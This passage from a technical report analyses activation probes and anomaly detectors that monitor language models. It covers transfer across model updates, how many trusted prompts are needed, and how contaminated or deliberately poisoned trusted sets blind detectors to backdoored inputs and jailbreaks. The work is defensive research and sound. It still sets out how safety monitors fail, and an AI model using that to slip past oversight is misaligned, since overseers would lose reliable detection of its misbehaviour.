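Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the same-model anchored probe's margin above chance (AUROC minus 0.5). That figure is the lowest of four task averages, and some individual tests fall below it. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.864 and the same-model probe 0.949, so the share is 81%. On TruthfulQA the share is 59%, and removing the selection step lowers the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.725.

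Matching dimensions alone don't make a probe portable. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and coordinates, but ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance on the trivia and safety tests. Anchored probes transferred well between the same two models.

Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which answered the fewest of those questions correctly. Probes trained on each of the other models performed near chance on it, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well. Transfer to a weak model also failed in a scale test. A probe trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model performed near chance on a 1-billion-parameter one. A probe trained on the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the larger one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself.

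A probe can also transfer poorly to a capable model. When the researchers moved the mathematics probe to GPT-oss 20B, its AUROC was 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. GPT-oss's angles contained the information, but the old decision rule did not extract it. An operator would need labelled examples from the new model to detect such a failure.

Anchors also have to resemble the inputs the monitor will see. Bakker and Louizos found that Toxic-chat's real conversations lay further from BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails' own prompts did. When they changed the model and also switched from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, AUROC was only 0.651. Adding anchors did not reliably help. Going from 300 to 600 anchors reduced the AUROC of transferred probes from 0.890 to 0.734 in one variant of the safety test and raised it slightly in others.

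The measured losses were larger at a fixed false-positive rate. In the mathematics test, an anchored probe trained on the same model it was tested on identified 49.1% of correct solutions while wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones, compared with 38.7% for a transferred probe. The 10% rate was set using the new model's own scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether an old alarm threshold would still work.

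### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

Moving a detector between unrelated models is harder than carrying it across most updates. To test something closer to a typical update, Bakker and Louizos followed the set-up of Duan's benchmark and trained probes to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. They then quantised two Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests. The global probe combined six layers, and each local probe read one of them. All the anchored probes used 315 prompts as anchors.

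In the main test, the researchers kept the anchor activations from the old version, so the operator would have nothing to recompute. They also tried re-encoding the anchors by running them through the updated model. The table shows the change in AUROC after fine-tuning, averaged over the six layers for ordinary and local probes.

| Model, method and training examples | Ordinary | Global, old anchors | Global, re-encoded | Local, old anchors | Local, re-encoded |
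|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, LoRA, 256 | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.032 | −0.068 | −0.040 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.065 | −0.040 | −0.026 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.034 | −0.074 | −0.068 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.058 | −0.071 | −0.076 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.130 | −0.067 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.065 | −0.033 |
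| 7B, QLoRA, 256 | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.067 | −0.034 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.015 | −0.075 | −0.044 |

With the old anchors, the global probe lost less than half as much AUROC as the ordinary probes in every row, and almost nothing on the larger model. On the 3B model, 4-bit quantisation reduced AUROC by 0.036 for the ordinary probes but only 0.003 for the global one. On the 7B model, quantisation made little difference to any of the probes.

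Re-encoding usually helped the local probes. It made little difference to the global probe after fine-tuning on 256 examples. After 512 examples, it increased the global probe's loss on the 3B model, though the results varied considerably between runs. Bakker and Louizos conclude that re-encoding is not a reliable replacement for keeping the old anchors.

This result is puzzling if the benefit is supposed to come from angles that survive a rotation, because they survive only when the input and the anchors rotate together. In the two-dimensional example, the quarter turn moves the input to (−1, 2) while the old anchor stays at (3, 0), so the angle between them grows from 26.6° to 116.6°. Something other than preserved angles must therefore have made the global probe stable with old anchors.

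Joining the layers is a likely reason. On the 7B model, a local anchored probe with old anchors lost more AUROC than an ordinary probe in all four rows, so anchoring alone increased the loss. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe trained on the same six joined layers, which would have separated the effect of joining from that of anchoring. Using cosines instead of angles nearly doubled the global probe's losses on the 3B model.

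### Ordinary probes and learned bridges

Ordinary probes still worked well in Tsatsos's tests, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. A probe moved from a base model to a distilled one (fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text) kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. If the rotation had been the only change, it should have kept 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignored.

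Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. This broader rotation matters more for a detector that uses every direction.

The probes' thresholds carried over less well than their rankings. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The rates are high even on the base models partly because Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold without tuning it.

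For unrelated models, an alternative to anchors is to train a small linear adapter for each model that converts its activations into a common format. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Beyond Token Probes* with ACT-ViT, a detector that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong. A large network shared by all the models classifies the converted activations.

For a new language model, the operator trains only the adapter and keeps the shared network frozen. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that this works better than standard probes. But training the adapter requires answers from the new model, labelled right or wrong. Collecting these is practical for trivia questions with known answers, but not when the operator has no examples of the misbehaviour the monitor should catch.

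Other bridges move interventions, which change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, earlier work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) fits a separate bridge for each pair of models. *PRISM* (2026) fits such a bridge between a smaller and a larger model using only harmless inputs:

1. Both models process the same inputs, and the operator subtracts each model's mean activation.
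2. The operator keeps only the leading principal components of each set of activations.
3. A ridge regression predicts the larger model's components from the smaller model's.
4. The larger model's components convert the prediction back into a full activation.

An operator with only a trusted set could follow this procedure, but for an anomaly detector it has the same weakness as the ridge map used for realignment. The second step discards everything outside the leading components, which may include the direction in which an anomaly stands out.

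### Would an anomaly detector benefit?

No published study appears to have tested an anomaly detector in anchor coordinates. Building one would be simple. The operator would use some trusted prompts as anchors, convert the rest to angles, and fit a mean and covariance matrix to those angles. After an update, the operator would re-encode the anchors and keep everything else.

For a probe, the attraction is that nobody has to label new examples. An anomaly detector has no such labels to replace, and re-encoding anchors takes the same kind of pass through the new model as refitting the baseline. Refitting also protects against more kinds of change. Suppose an update turns every activation x into Tx + b, where T is any invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. The trusted mean becomes Tm + b and the covariance matrix becomes TSTᵀ, so the refitted squared Mahalanobis distance is

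(x − m)ᵀ Tᵀ (T S Tᵀ)⁻¹ T (x − m) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Every input keeps its old distance, so the old threshold remains correct. This holds for the uneven stretch and the shift that changed the angles in the example, as long as there are enough trusted prompts to make S invertible. Anchors could get the same protection if the operator first whitened the activations with each version's own mean and covariance, but computing those already refits the Mahalanobis detector. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) combines whitening with relative representations.

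Anchors are more useful when a replacement model has a different number of coordinates, because 300 anchors produce 300 angles on either model. But the old statistics might no longer describe harmless inputs, and a Mahalanobis detector would add up the movement in all 300 angles. Under the same Gaussian assumptions as before, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each whitened direction would raise a 1% false-positive rate to about 11%.

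An operator with only a trusted set also has a narrower choice of anchors, because the set contains no unsafe prompts. Moschella and colleagues recommend taking anchors from every class that a classifier must distinguish, and about 44% of the anchors in the Qwen2.5 tests were unsafe prompts. The good results for labelled probes may depend partly on measuring how close an input is to known harmful examples.

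Angles also discard information that an anomaly detector might need. Doubling an activation's length leaves every angle the same, so angles can't reveal an anomaly that appears only as an unusual length. Small movements in unusual directions are hard to detect too, because with 300 anchors in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,796 independent directions are perpendicular to every anchor.

Suppose a typical activation has a length of 100, and harmless activations have a standard deviation of only 0.25 in one of those directions. An anomaly that moves an activation 5 units along that direction puts it 20 standard deviations from normal. This adds 400 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, which is more than four times the usual standard deviation of that score. But the angle to an anchor 36.9° away changes by less than 0.1°.

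## How much unlabelled clean data is enough?

Refitting a baseline requires trusted prompts, but they don't need labels. The operator uses them to set the alarm threshold, estimate the reference statistics, and represent every harmless use of the model that will be monitored. A set large enough for one of these purposes can be far too small for another.

### The alarm threshold

Suppose the operator scores n trusted prompts that weren't used to fit the detector, sets the threshold at the k-th highest score, and flags any input that scores at or above it. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, k is 10. The false-positive rate across all harmless inputs in deployment will rarely be exactly 1%, because a different thousand prompts would have had a different tenth-highest score.

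The size of this error doesn't depend on how the detector works. Replace each trusted prompt's score with the share of all harmless inputs that would score higher. If scores never tie, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the n shares behave like n random points on a line. The true false-positive rate is the k-th smallest of them, which follows a Beta distribution:

true false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

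With 200 prompts and a 1% target, k is 2. The rate averages 1%, but its 95% range runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 1,000 prompts the range is 0.5% to 1.7%, and with 5,000 it is 0.7% to 1.3%. The relative error depends almost entirely on k, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative error.

| Target rate | Fewest prompts that can support it | Prompts for a true rate of about 0.5 to 1.7 times the target | Prompts for about 0.75 to 1.3 times the target |
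|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 19 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The minimum comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any detector's scores into error rates without assuming a particular distribution. As Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) explain in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, a new input gets the p-value

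p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

and the monitor flags it if p is at or below the target rate. Even an input that outscores all n reference prompts gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 prompts nothing can reach 1%.

If the reference prompts and the new harmless input are independent draws from the same source, this rule flags the input with a probability no higher than the target. That probability is an average over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the Beta distribution describes how far the false-positive rate for that set may be from the average.

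This arithmetic applies to any score, so Shire and Kim's results with labelled probes offer a check on it. Before any update, they split their harmless prompts at random 1,000 times. For each split, they set the threshold on 1,000 prompts, measured the false-positive rate on 2,000 others, and recorded the difference between that rate and its target on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of this error at a 5% target was 0.36 to 0.45 times its value at 1%. The formula predicts about 0.45, because k is five times larger at 5% and the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of k.

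This scatter can also hide the effect of an update. At the 1% target, only two of seven updates moved the rate clearly further from its target than the random choice of prompts already had, compared with six of seven at the 5% target.

All of this assumes the prompts are independent. If a thousand prompts come from a hundred users who each sent ten near-copies of one request, the ten highest scores might all belong to one user, and the set is worth closer to a hundred independent prompts. The same problem arises with a detector that reads every token, because 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each give 200,000 activations but only 1,000 independent texts.

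### The reference statistics

A covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than a mean. For activations with d coordinates, it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. Because n activations vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean, the estimated matrix has no inverse unless n exceeds d.

Software can get round this with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions in which the trusted activations don't vary. But the resulting distances are useless for setting a threshold, because with n = 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, and barring exact coincidences, every trusted prompt is the same squared distance from the mean, (n − 1)²/n, or about 998.

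When n does exceed d, the matrix has an inverse, but a noisy one. It underestimates the variance in some directions and overestimates it in others, and inversion magnifies the underestimates. If the activations are Gaussian, the expected squared distance of a new harmless input is

E[d²(x)] = d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) ≈ d × n/(n − d − 2)

compared with d for a perfectly known mean and covariance. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 prompts, the factor n/(n − d − 2) is 1.69, so new harmless inputs average about 6,940 instead of 4,096.

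The 10,000 prompts used to fit the matrix still score almost exactly 4,096 on average, because the matrix fits their chance variation as well as the real pattern. A perfectly calibrated score would have a standard deviation of only about 90, so a threshold set on those same prompts would flag practically every new input, harmless or not. Held-out prompts avoid this problem because, like future traffic, they were not used to fit the matrix.

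A held-out threshold corrects the false-positive rate, but it can't restore the detector's sensitivity. Sensitivity here means the extra squared distance an anomaly adds, divided by the standard deviation of harmless scores. When n and d are large, the noisy inverse multiplies the extra distance by about 1/(1 − d/n) on average, but it multiplies the standard deviation by that factor to the power 3/2. Sensitivity therefore falls to about √(1 − d/n) of what a perfect matrix would give.

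| Directions (d) | Prompts used for fitting (n) | Inflation of new harmless distances | Sensitivity retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 1.35 | 87% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 97% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.01 | 71% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1.11 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 5.54 | 43% |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 1.69 | 77% |
| 4,096 | 41,000 | 1.11 | 95% |

Ten trusted prompts per direction keep about 95% of the sensitivity. At that rate, a full matrix in a model with 4,096 coordinates takes about 41,000 prompts.

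### Doing without the full matrix

An operator with only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts has to estimate fewer parameters. The simplest option is to measure distance only along the leading principal components, which reduces d. With 50 components, 500 prompts give the ten-to-one ratio of prompts to dimensions. The distance then misses any change that lies entirely outside those components.

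Shrinkage keeps all the directions. It blends the estimated matrix S with a much simpler one:

S* = (1 − ρ)S + ρvI

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance across coordinates, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a widely used formula for choosing ρ from the data, with more shrinkage when S is noisier. The blended matrix has an inverse if ρ is above 0, because no direction has a variance below ρv.

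That floor also makes the detector less sensitive to anomalies in low-variance directions. Suppose the average variance is 1, ρ is 0.1, and harmless activations have a variance of only 0.0025 in some direction. An anomaly that moves an activation one unit in that direction moves it 20 standard deviations, which would add 400 to the squared distance without shrinkage. Shrinkage raises the variance in that direction to about 0.1, so the anomaly adds only about 10 and scores as barely unusual.

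A third option is to ignore the correlations between coordinates and keep only a mean and standard deviation for each. This avoids inverting a matrix, and 200 prompts are enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 5%. But in the two-dimensional example at the start, it would give inputs A and B the same squared distance, 3.6, so the detector couldn't tell the harmless input from the anomaly.

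### A detector fitted to 200 examples

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, combined the last two options in an anomaly detector that needs 200 clean examples. It works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, the detector subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's. This gives one vector per layer, which records what changed between the two.
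2. For each layer, the operator computes the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over the 200 examples. The layer's score is the length of the vector after rescaling by these numbers.
3. The operator rescales the layer scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the clean examples.
4. The final score is the Mahalanobis distance of the whole set of layer scores, using a covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
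5. The threshold is set to flag 10% of clean examples.

The only covariance matrix in this design describes the layers, not the coordinates. The four models tested had 28 to 48 layers, so the largest matrix had 1,176 distinct entries instead of millions. Shrinkage applies only to that matrix, so it doesn't change the small standard deviations of individual coordinates. According to Min and colleagues, the most informative anomalies appear in those low-variance coordinates.

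Even with such a small baseline, the detector missed only 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoored inputs on average, depending on the model. These averages exclude two fine-tuned models that the researchers judged corrupted. Including them raises the averages for the two affected architectures from 4.2% to 9.4% and from 1.3% to 6.8%.

The detector also caught 92–100% of prompts that told the model to role-play an unrestricted AI. In a further test, it learned from only 80 clean emails or coding questions at a time and caught every hidden instruction to switch tasks. Its detection rate for malicious code hidden in coding questions ranged from 43% on Llama 3 8B to 100% on Qwen2.5 14B.

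The detector had more trouble with plainly worded harmful requests, flagging 27% of them on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. LLMScan, a rival detector trained on labelled attacks, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these requests for every model, so the models did process them differently from clean ones. But LLMScan also measures different signals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap more clean examples would close.

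The average false-positive rate exceeded the 10% target, at 12.5–15.7% in the backdoor tests and 13–22% in the jailbreak tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation with only 200 examples. Random error in the threshold would put 95% of false-positive rates between 6.2% and 14.4%, with about half below the target. In the backdoor tests, however, the rate was above 10% in 53 of 56 combinations of model, task and attack. This suggests a consistent bias, although the combinations may share many clean prompts and so aren't 56 independent trials.

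The way the threshold is set is a plausible cause. Min and colleagues score each clean example after leaving it out, a standard way to use all the data for both fitting and testing. But as they describe it, they refit only the layer matrix each time, so the coordinate means and standard deviations still include the example being scored.

For Gaussian activations and 200 examples, this makes a new input's squared layer score about 2% higher, on average, than a calibration example's. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently, 2% would be about 0.9 standard deviations of that score. Real coordinates are correlated, so the shift is probably fewer standard deviations than that, but it raises the score at every layer. A single-layer version of the detector overshot by less, with average rates of 10.7–13.9%.

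The result with 80 examples fits this explanation poorly. The gap should be about 5%, yet the false-positive rates were 13–19%, not much worse than with 200 examples. An operator could settle the question with little effort by refitting every statistic for each omitted example, or by setting the threshold on separate prompts.

The 10% target also makes the task easier, because the threshold depends on the twentieth-highest of 200 scores rather than the second-highest, as it would at a 1% target. With false-positive rates this high, 200 examples are enough for this detector only where false alarms do very little harm.

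### Varying the number of clean samples

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, varied the amount of clean data directly. Their method detects backdoored inputs and then retrains the model to remove the backdoor. The detection score is mostly a Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance matrix, measured at three layers. Another term, weighted at 10%, reflects whether the changes from layer to layer are concentrated in one direction. The three layers are those that best separate the ordinary classes of the task, such as positive and negative reviews, so the clean data need task labels but no examples of misbehaviour.

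The experiment used short film reviews and four models, ranging from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. For each sample size, Hu and colleagues used half the clean examples to fit the detector and half to set the threshold. They report high AUROCs at every sample size and competitive detection with as few as 200 examples.

The covariance matrix must then be estimated from 100 examples, although the activations have 768 coordinates in BERT and more in the larger models. Without shrinkage the matrix would have no inverse, so the result is good evidence that shrinkage can make a small set usable. The choice of layers also mattered a lot. For one backdoor in the Llama model, measuring distance at every layer instead of three lowered AUROC from 0.944 to 0.800 with the same clean data.

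But AUROC does not depend on the threshold. With 100 examples and the paper's 5% target, the Beta distribution gives a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.9% for the actual false-positive rate. In the main experiments, the rate averaged 5.9% across three datasets. Film reviews are also far less varied than the text a general-purpose assistant receives.

### Covering every use

A detector may flag harmless uses that are missing from its trusted set, so the operator also needs enough prompts to include rare uses. If a use makes up a share q of traffic, a random sample of n prompts misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a use that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the chance of missing it is 37% with 1,000 prompts and 5% with 3,000. About 3/q prompts give a 95% chance of including a use at least once.

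Rare uses can add up to a significant share of traffic. If a hundred different uses each make up 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss about 37 of them, which together account for 3.7% of inputs. If the detector gives all of these high scores, a held-out random sample will contain them in about the same proportion, and the operator will have to raise the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. The rate then looks correct, but the monitor has become less sensitive for all users.

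A low overall rate can also hide a complete failure for one group. A monitor that flags every input from a use with 0.1% of traffic adds only 0.1 percentage points to its false-positive rate, even though everyone who depends on that use is affected. To check a 1% rate within that use, the operator would need at least 99 prompts from it, and would have to sample about 100,000 prompts at random to find them. Collecting prompts separately for each known use takes much less work.

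Experiments support treating coverage as a requirement separate from quantity. Min and colleagues found that a baseline from general instructions didn't transfer to emails or coding questions, so they fitted a new one for each from 80 examples. Chen and colleagues' detector, trained on far more data, also raised many false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. When the trusted set lacks a particular use, 80 examples of that use help more than thousands of examples of something else.

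### Stored prompts or fresh ones?

After an update, an operator can reuse the stored trusted set or collect fresh prompts from current traffic. The two options worked about equally well when Shire and Kim reset their thresholds, but the fresh prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when traffic changes.

When the same stored prompts go through both versions, any change in their scores comes from the update. With fresh prompts, a change may also come from different traffic or from random variation in which prompts were sampled.

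Unlabelled clean samples stop being sufficient when they no longer represent the traffic. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study of labelled probes in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. The source matters even without an update, since Shire and Kim's Mistral probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous at more than five times the target rate before its update.

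New uses are the most obvious reason to collect more clean data. If an update adds a skill, people will start sending new kinds of requests, which the stored set can't contain. The same problem arises when an update allows longer inputs. The maximum input grew from 8,192 tokens in Llama 3 to 131,072 in Llama 3.1, so prompts stored for the old model can't represent the longest documents the new one accepts.

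A new input format is easier to handle, as long as the operator has stored the conversations themselves rather than the exact text the old model received. For example, Llama 3.1 Instruct adds a default system message that Llama 3 Instruct lacked, and the operator can put the stored conversations into the new format before running them. A baseline taken in the old format would measure activations that the deployed model never produces.

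Some prompts may also have been in the update's training data. The model may then process them differently from similar prompts it wasn't trained on. If training has made their activations unusually uniform, the operator will set the threshold too low, just as if the prompts had been used to fit the detector.

Trusted prompts taken from public datasets could realistically also appear in the update's training data. Before fine-tuning, Shire and Kim had to remove 7,598 training examples from one safety dataset and 2,243 from another because their prompts matched prompts in the study's own data. Their check still missed some test items in the first dataset because it didn't search the later turns of conversations. An operator who controls the training data should search all of it for the trusted prompts. An operator who gets the update from a supplier needs at least some prompts that have never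 been public, and can compare their scores with those of the older prompts. If the older prompts score consistently lower, the operator should use the private ones to set the threshold.

### Sizes by detector and target rate

Each total in the table is the number of prompts used for fitting plus the number of held-out prompts needed to keep the true false-positive rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 times its target. Three of the fitting sizes follow the rule of ten prompts per direction. The other two come from experiments by Min and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, not from a general formula.

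| Detector | Prompts for fitting | Total, 5% target | Total, 1% target | Total, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk covariance, one narrow task | 100 | 300 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Separate coordinates, combined across layers | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| Mahalanobis distance on one probe output from each of 32 layers | 320 | 520 | 1,320 | 10,320 |
| Mahalanobis distance on 50 principal components | 500 | 700 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
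| Mahalanobis distance on 4,096 coordinates, no shrinkage | 41,000 | 41,200 | 42,000 | 51,000 |

For the first four detectors, setting the threshold uses most of the data when the target is 1% or stricter. Covering rare uses can raise any of these totals. To include uses that make up 0.1% of traffic, a general-purpose service needs about 3,000 random prompts for fitting, whichever detector it uses. A cluster-based detector with a separate threshold for each group needs at least 99 held-out prompts per group for a 1% target, so 98 groups would need about 9,700.

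The main constraint is likely to be the time people need to check responses. At 30 seconds per response, checking 1,500 takes about 12 hours and checking 42,000 takes 350, and the work has to be repeated after every update. An operator who expects frequent updates therefore has a good reason to choose a detector with few directions, even if a full matrix would detect somewhat more.

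## What if the trusted prompts are contaminated?

People who check thousands of responses will make mistakes, so the trusted set may contain some of the inputs the detector should flag. An update can also contaminate the set if the new version gives a harmful answer to a prompt the old one handled safely. Someone who supplies prompts or can edit the stored set may also add such inputs deliberately. All of this can happen even if the model's weights are sound.

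Contaminated prompts in the data used for fitting make the detector less sensitive to similar anomalies. If they are in the held-out data, they raise the alarm threshold, which makes the detector less sensitive to every kind of anomaly.

### Contaminants in the fitting data

Suppose that harmless activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction. A share e of the trusted set consists of contaminants centred at a distance m along one direction, with the same spread as the harmless prompts. The mean of the whole set then moves to em, and the variance along that direction grows to 1 + e(1 − e)m². An anomalous input in the same place as the contaminants has a squared distance of

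(m − em)² / (1 + e(1 − e)m²) = (1 − e)²m² / (1 + e(1 − e)m²)

instead of m². Most of the reduction comes from the larger variance. With m = 10 and 1% contamination, the mean moves by only 0.1, but the variance almost doubles, to 1.99, and the anomaly's distance falls from 10 to 7.0.

| Contamination | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | Limit for very large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | None |
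| 0.1% | 4.9 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The limit exists because more extreme contaminants also inflate the variance more. As m grows, the squared distance approaches (1 − e)/e.

Contamination hurts a detector most when it uses many directions, because an anomaly then has to stand out from the ordinary variation in all of them. Under a Gaussian model with 4,096 directions and a 1% false-positive rate, a detector with a clean baseline should catch about 97% of anomalies at m = 20. With 1% contamination in the fitting data, it should catch about 7%, even if the threshold comes from clean prompts.

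The contaminants have this effect only on anomalies that share their direction. If 1% of the prompts are contaminated and the contaminants are split evenly among ten unrelated kinds, each with its own direction, then each kind makes up only 0.1% of the prompts, and an anomaly at m = 10 still has a distance of 9.5.

The count of unseen features is the detector most vulnerable to contamination, because it treats a feature as normal if it was active on even one trusted prompt. A single contaminant can remove from the count the features that would have exposed similar inputs. The local outlier factor compares an input with its nearest neighbours, so a cluster of contaminants about as large as that neighbourhood can make an anomaly look normal. Functional attribution should be more robust, because it averages an input's correlation with every reference input. At 1% contamination, an anomaly with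 a correlation of 0 with the clean references and 1 with the contaminants would score only 0.01.

Here, e is the share of abnormal activations, which may be smaller than the share of abnormal inputs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests contamination with AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The researchers added failed runs to a trusted set of 21 successful ones until failures made up 30% of the set. The AUROC of a signal from inside the model hardly changed (0.842 to 0.849), while that of a signal based on the agent's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

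The internal signal's reference statistics came from individual steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal. The text signal used one vector for each whole run, so every failure added its distinctive text to the trusted mean. But the trusted set was very small, and AUROC doesn't show how contamination would affect a threshold.

### Contaminants that raise the threshold

With a 1% false-positive target and 1,000 held-out prompts, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If five contaminants score above every harmless prompt, the threshold falls at the fifth-highest harmless score, and the false-positive rate drops to about 0.5%. If ten do, the threshold is the lowest of those ten contaminants' scores, and the monitor flags only inputs that score at least that high.

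A larger reference set doesn't help if 1% of it is still contaminated, but a looser false-positive target does. At a 5% target, the same ten contaminants fill only ten of the 50 highest places, so the false-positive rate falls only to about 4%.

Shire and Kim measured how much contamination reduces detection by probes trained with labels. In the nine cases from their first phase, probes with a threshold re-set on 1,000 clean stored prompts caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts. When they deliberately contaminated 0.5% of the stored prompts, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in four cases. At 1% contamination, the probes caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine cases.

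Resetting the threshold uses only the order of the scores, so an anomaly detector can fail in the same way. The same amount of accidental contamination would usually do less harm, because some contaminants would score below the threshold.

Realignment was much less affected. It fits a map to all the prompts together, so ten contaminated prompts out of 1,000 have little weight. Shire and Kim had predicted that contamination of up to 1% would change the false-positive rate by at least a factor of two in 80% of their tests, but it did so in only five of 162.

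That result covers only false alarms in probes. An anomaly detector could also miss anomalies if the old version handled a contaminated prompt normally and the new version handles it abnormally. The map would then learn from that pair to turn the abnormal activation into a normal one.

### How contamination affects false alarms

Bashari and colleagues worked out when a contaminated reference set still keeps false alarms under control. Let n₀ be the number of harmless reference inputs, n₁ the number of contaminants and α the target rate. Let F be the share of contaminants that score at or below the threshold, with E[F] its average over possible reference sets. Then

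false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F])

The false-alarm rate stays within its target α if, on average, more than a share α of the contaminants score above the threshold. Almost any useful detector should meet this condition. For example, with 990 harmless inputs, ten contaminants and a 1% target, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.5% if half the contaminants score above the threshold, and at most 1.01% if none do.

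Under the same assumptions as the conformal rule for clean reference data, a small amount of contamination causes some missed detections but adds almost no false alarms.

Bashari and colleagues measured that effect on six image collections, using ordinary photographs as the normal inputs and images from other datasets as outliers. They contaminated the training data and the reference set at the same rate. The table gives results for a 1% target and expresses detections as a multiple of the number caught using the contaminated reference set.

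| Contamination | False-positive rate, contaminated reference | Detections, fully clean reference | Detections after people check 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 | 1.79 |

At 5% contamination, a clean reference set would have allowed almost twice as many detections. The gap was smaller at a 3% target, where a clean set would have allowed 1.45 times as many. The detector's training data were contaminated throughout, so these figures don't include any harm done during fitting.

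The last column shows a repair that Bashari and colleagues call Label-Trim. A person checks the 50 reference inputs with the highest scores and removes only the actual outliers. This recovers most of the lost detections because only the highest scores affect the threshold. Checking 50 random inputs and keeping only the harmless ones would be useless at a 1% target, because a set that small can't support that rate.

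Removing high scores without checking them raises the false-positive rate. If the set was clean, deleting the top 1% of scores doubles a 1% false-positive rate, because every deleted input was harmless. In the same experiments, removing as many top scores as there were contaminants produced false-positive rates of 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%.

Label-Trim requires someone who can recognise a contaminant on inspection, but not examples of misbehaviour in advance. Its approximate guarantee on false alarms covers at most α(n + 1) checks, where α is the target false-alarm rate and n is the size of the reference set. At a 1% target, a reference set of 1,000 inputs allows ten checks, and 50 checks require about 5,000 inputs. In one test, Bashari and colleagues exceeded this limit and still met the target.

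### Robust estimation

Statisticians have long used robust estimates to limit the influence of outliers without having to identify them. The simplest method replaces each coordinate's mean with its median, and its standard deviation with a rescaled median distance from that median. In the example with 5% contamination and m = 10, an anomaly measured along that one coordinate would have a distance of about 9.3, compared with 4.0 using ordinary statistics. But this method ignores correlations between coordinates.

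Trimming keeps the correlations. The operator fits a mean and covariance matrix to the whole trusted set, removes the most distant few percent of prompts, and fits again. But the first fit includes the contaminants, which reduces their measured distances. With 50 directions, 5% contamination and m = 10, trimming the most distant 5% of prompts would remove only about a third of the contaminants.

The minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, avoids starting from the contaminated fit. It searches for the most compact subset of a chosen size, say 75% of the prompts. The determinant of a covariance matrix reflects the volume of the cloud of points, and contaminants usually make that volume larger. A common algorithm works as follows:

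1. The operator draws a small random subset and computes its mean and covariance matrix.
2. Using these, the operator measures the distance of every prompt in the trusted set.
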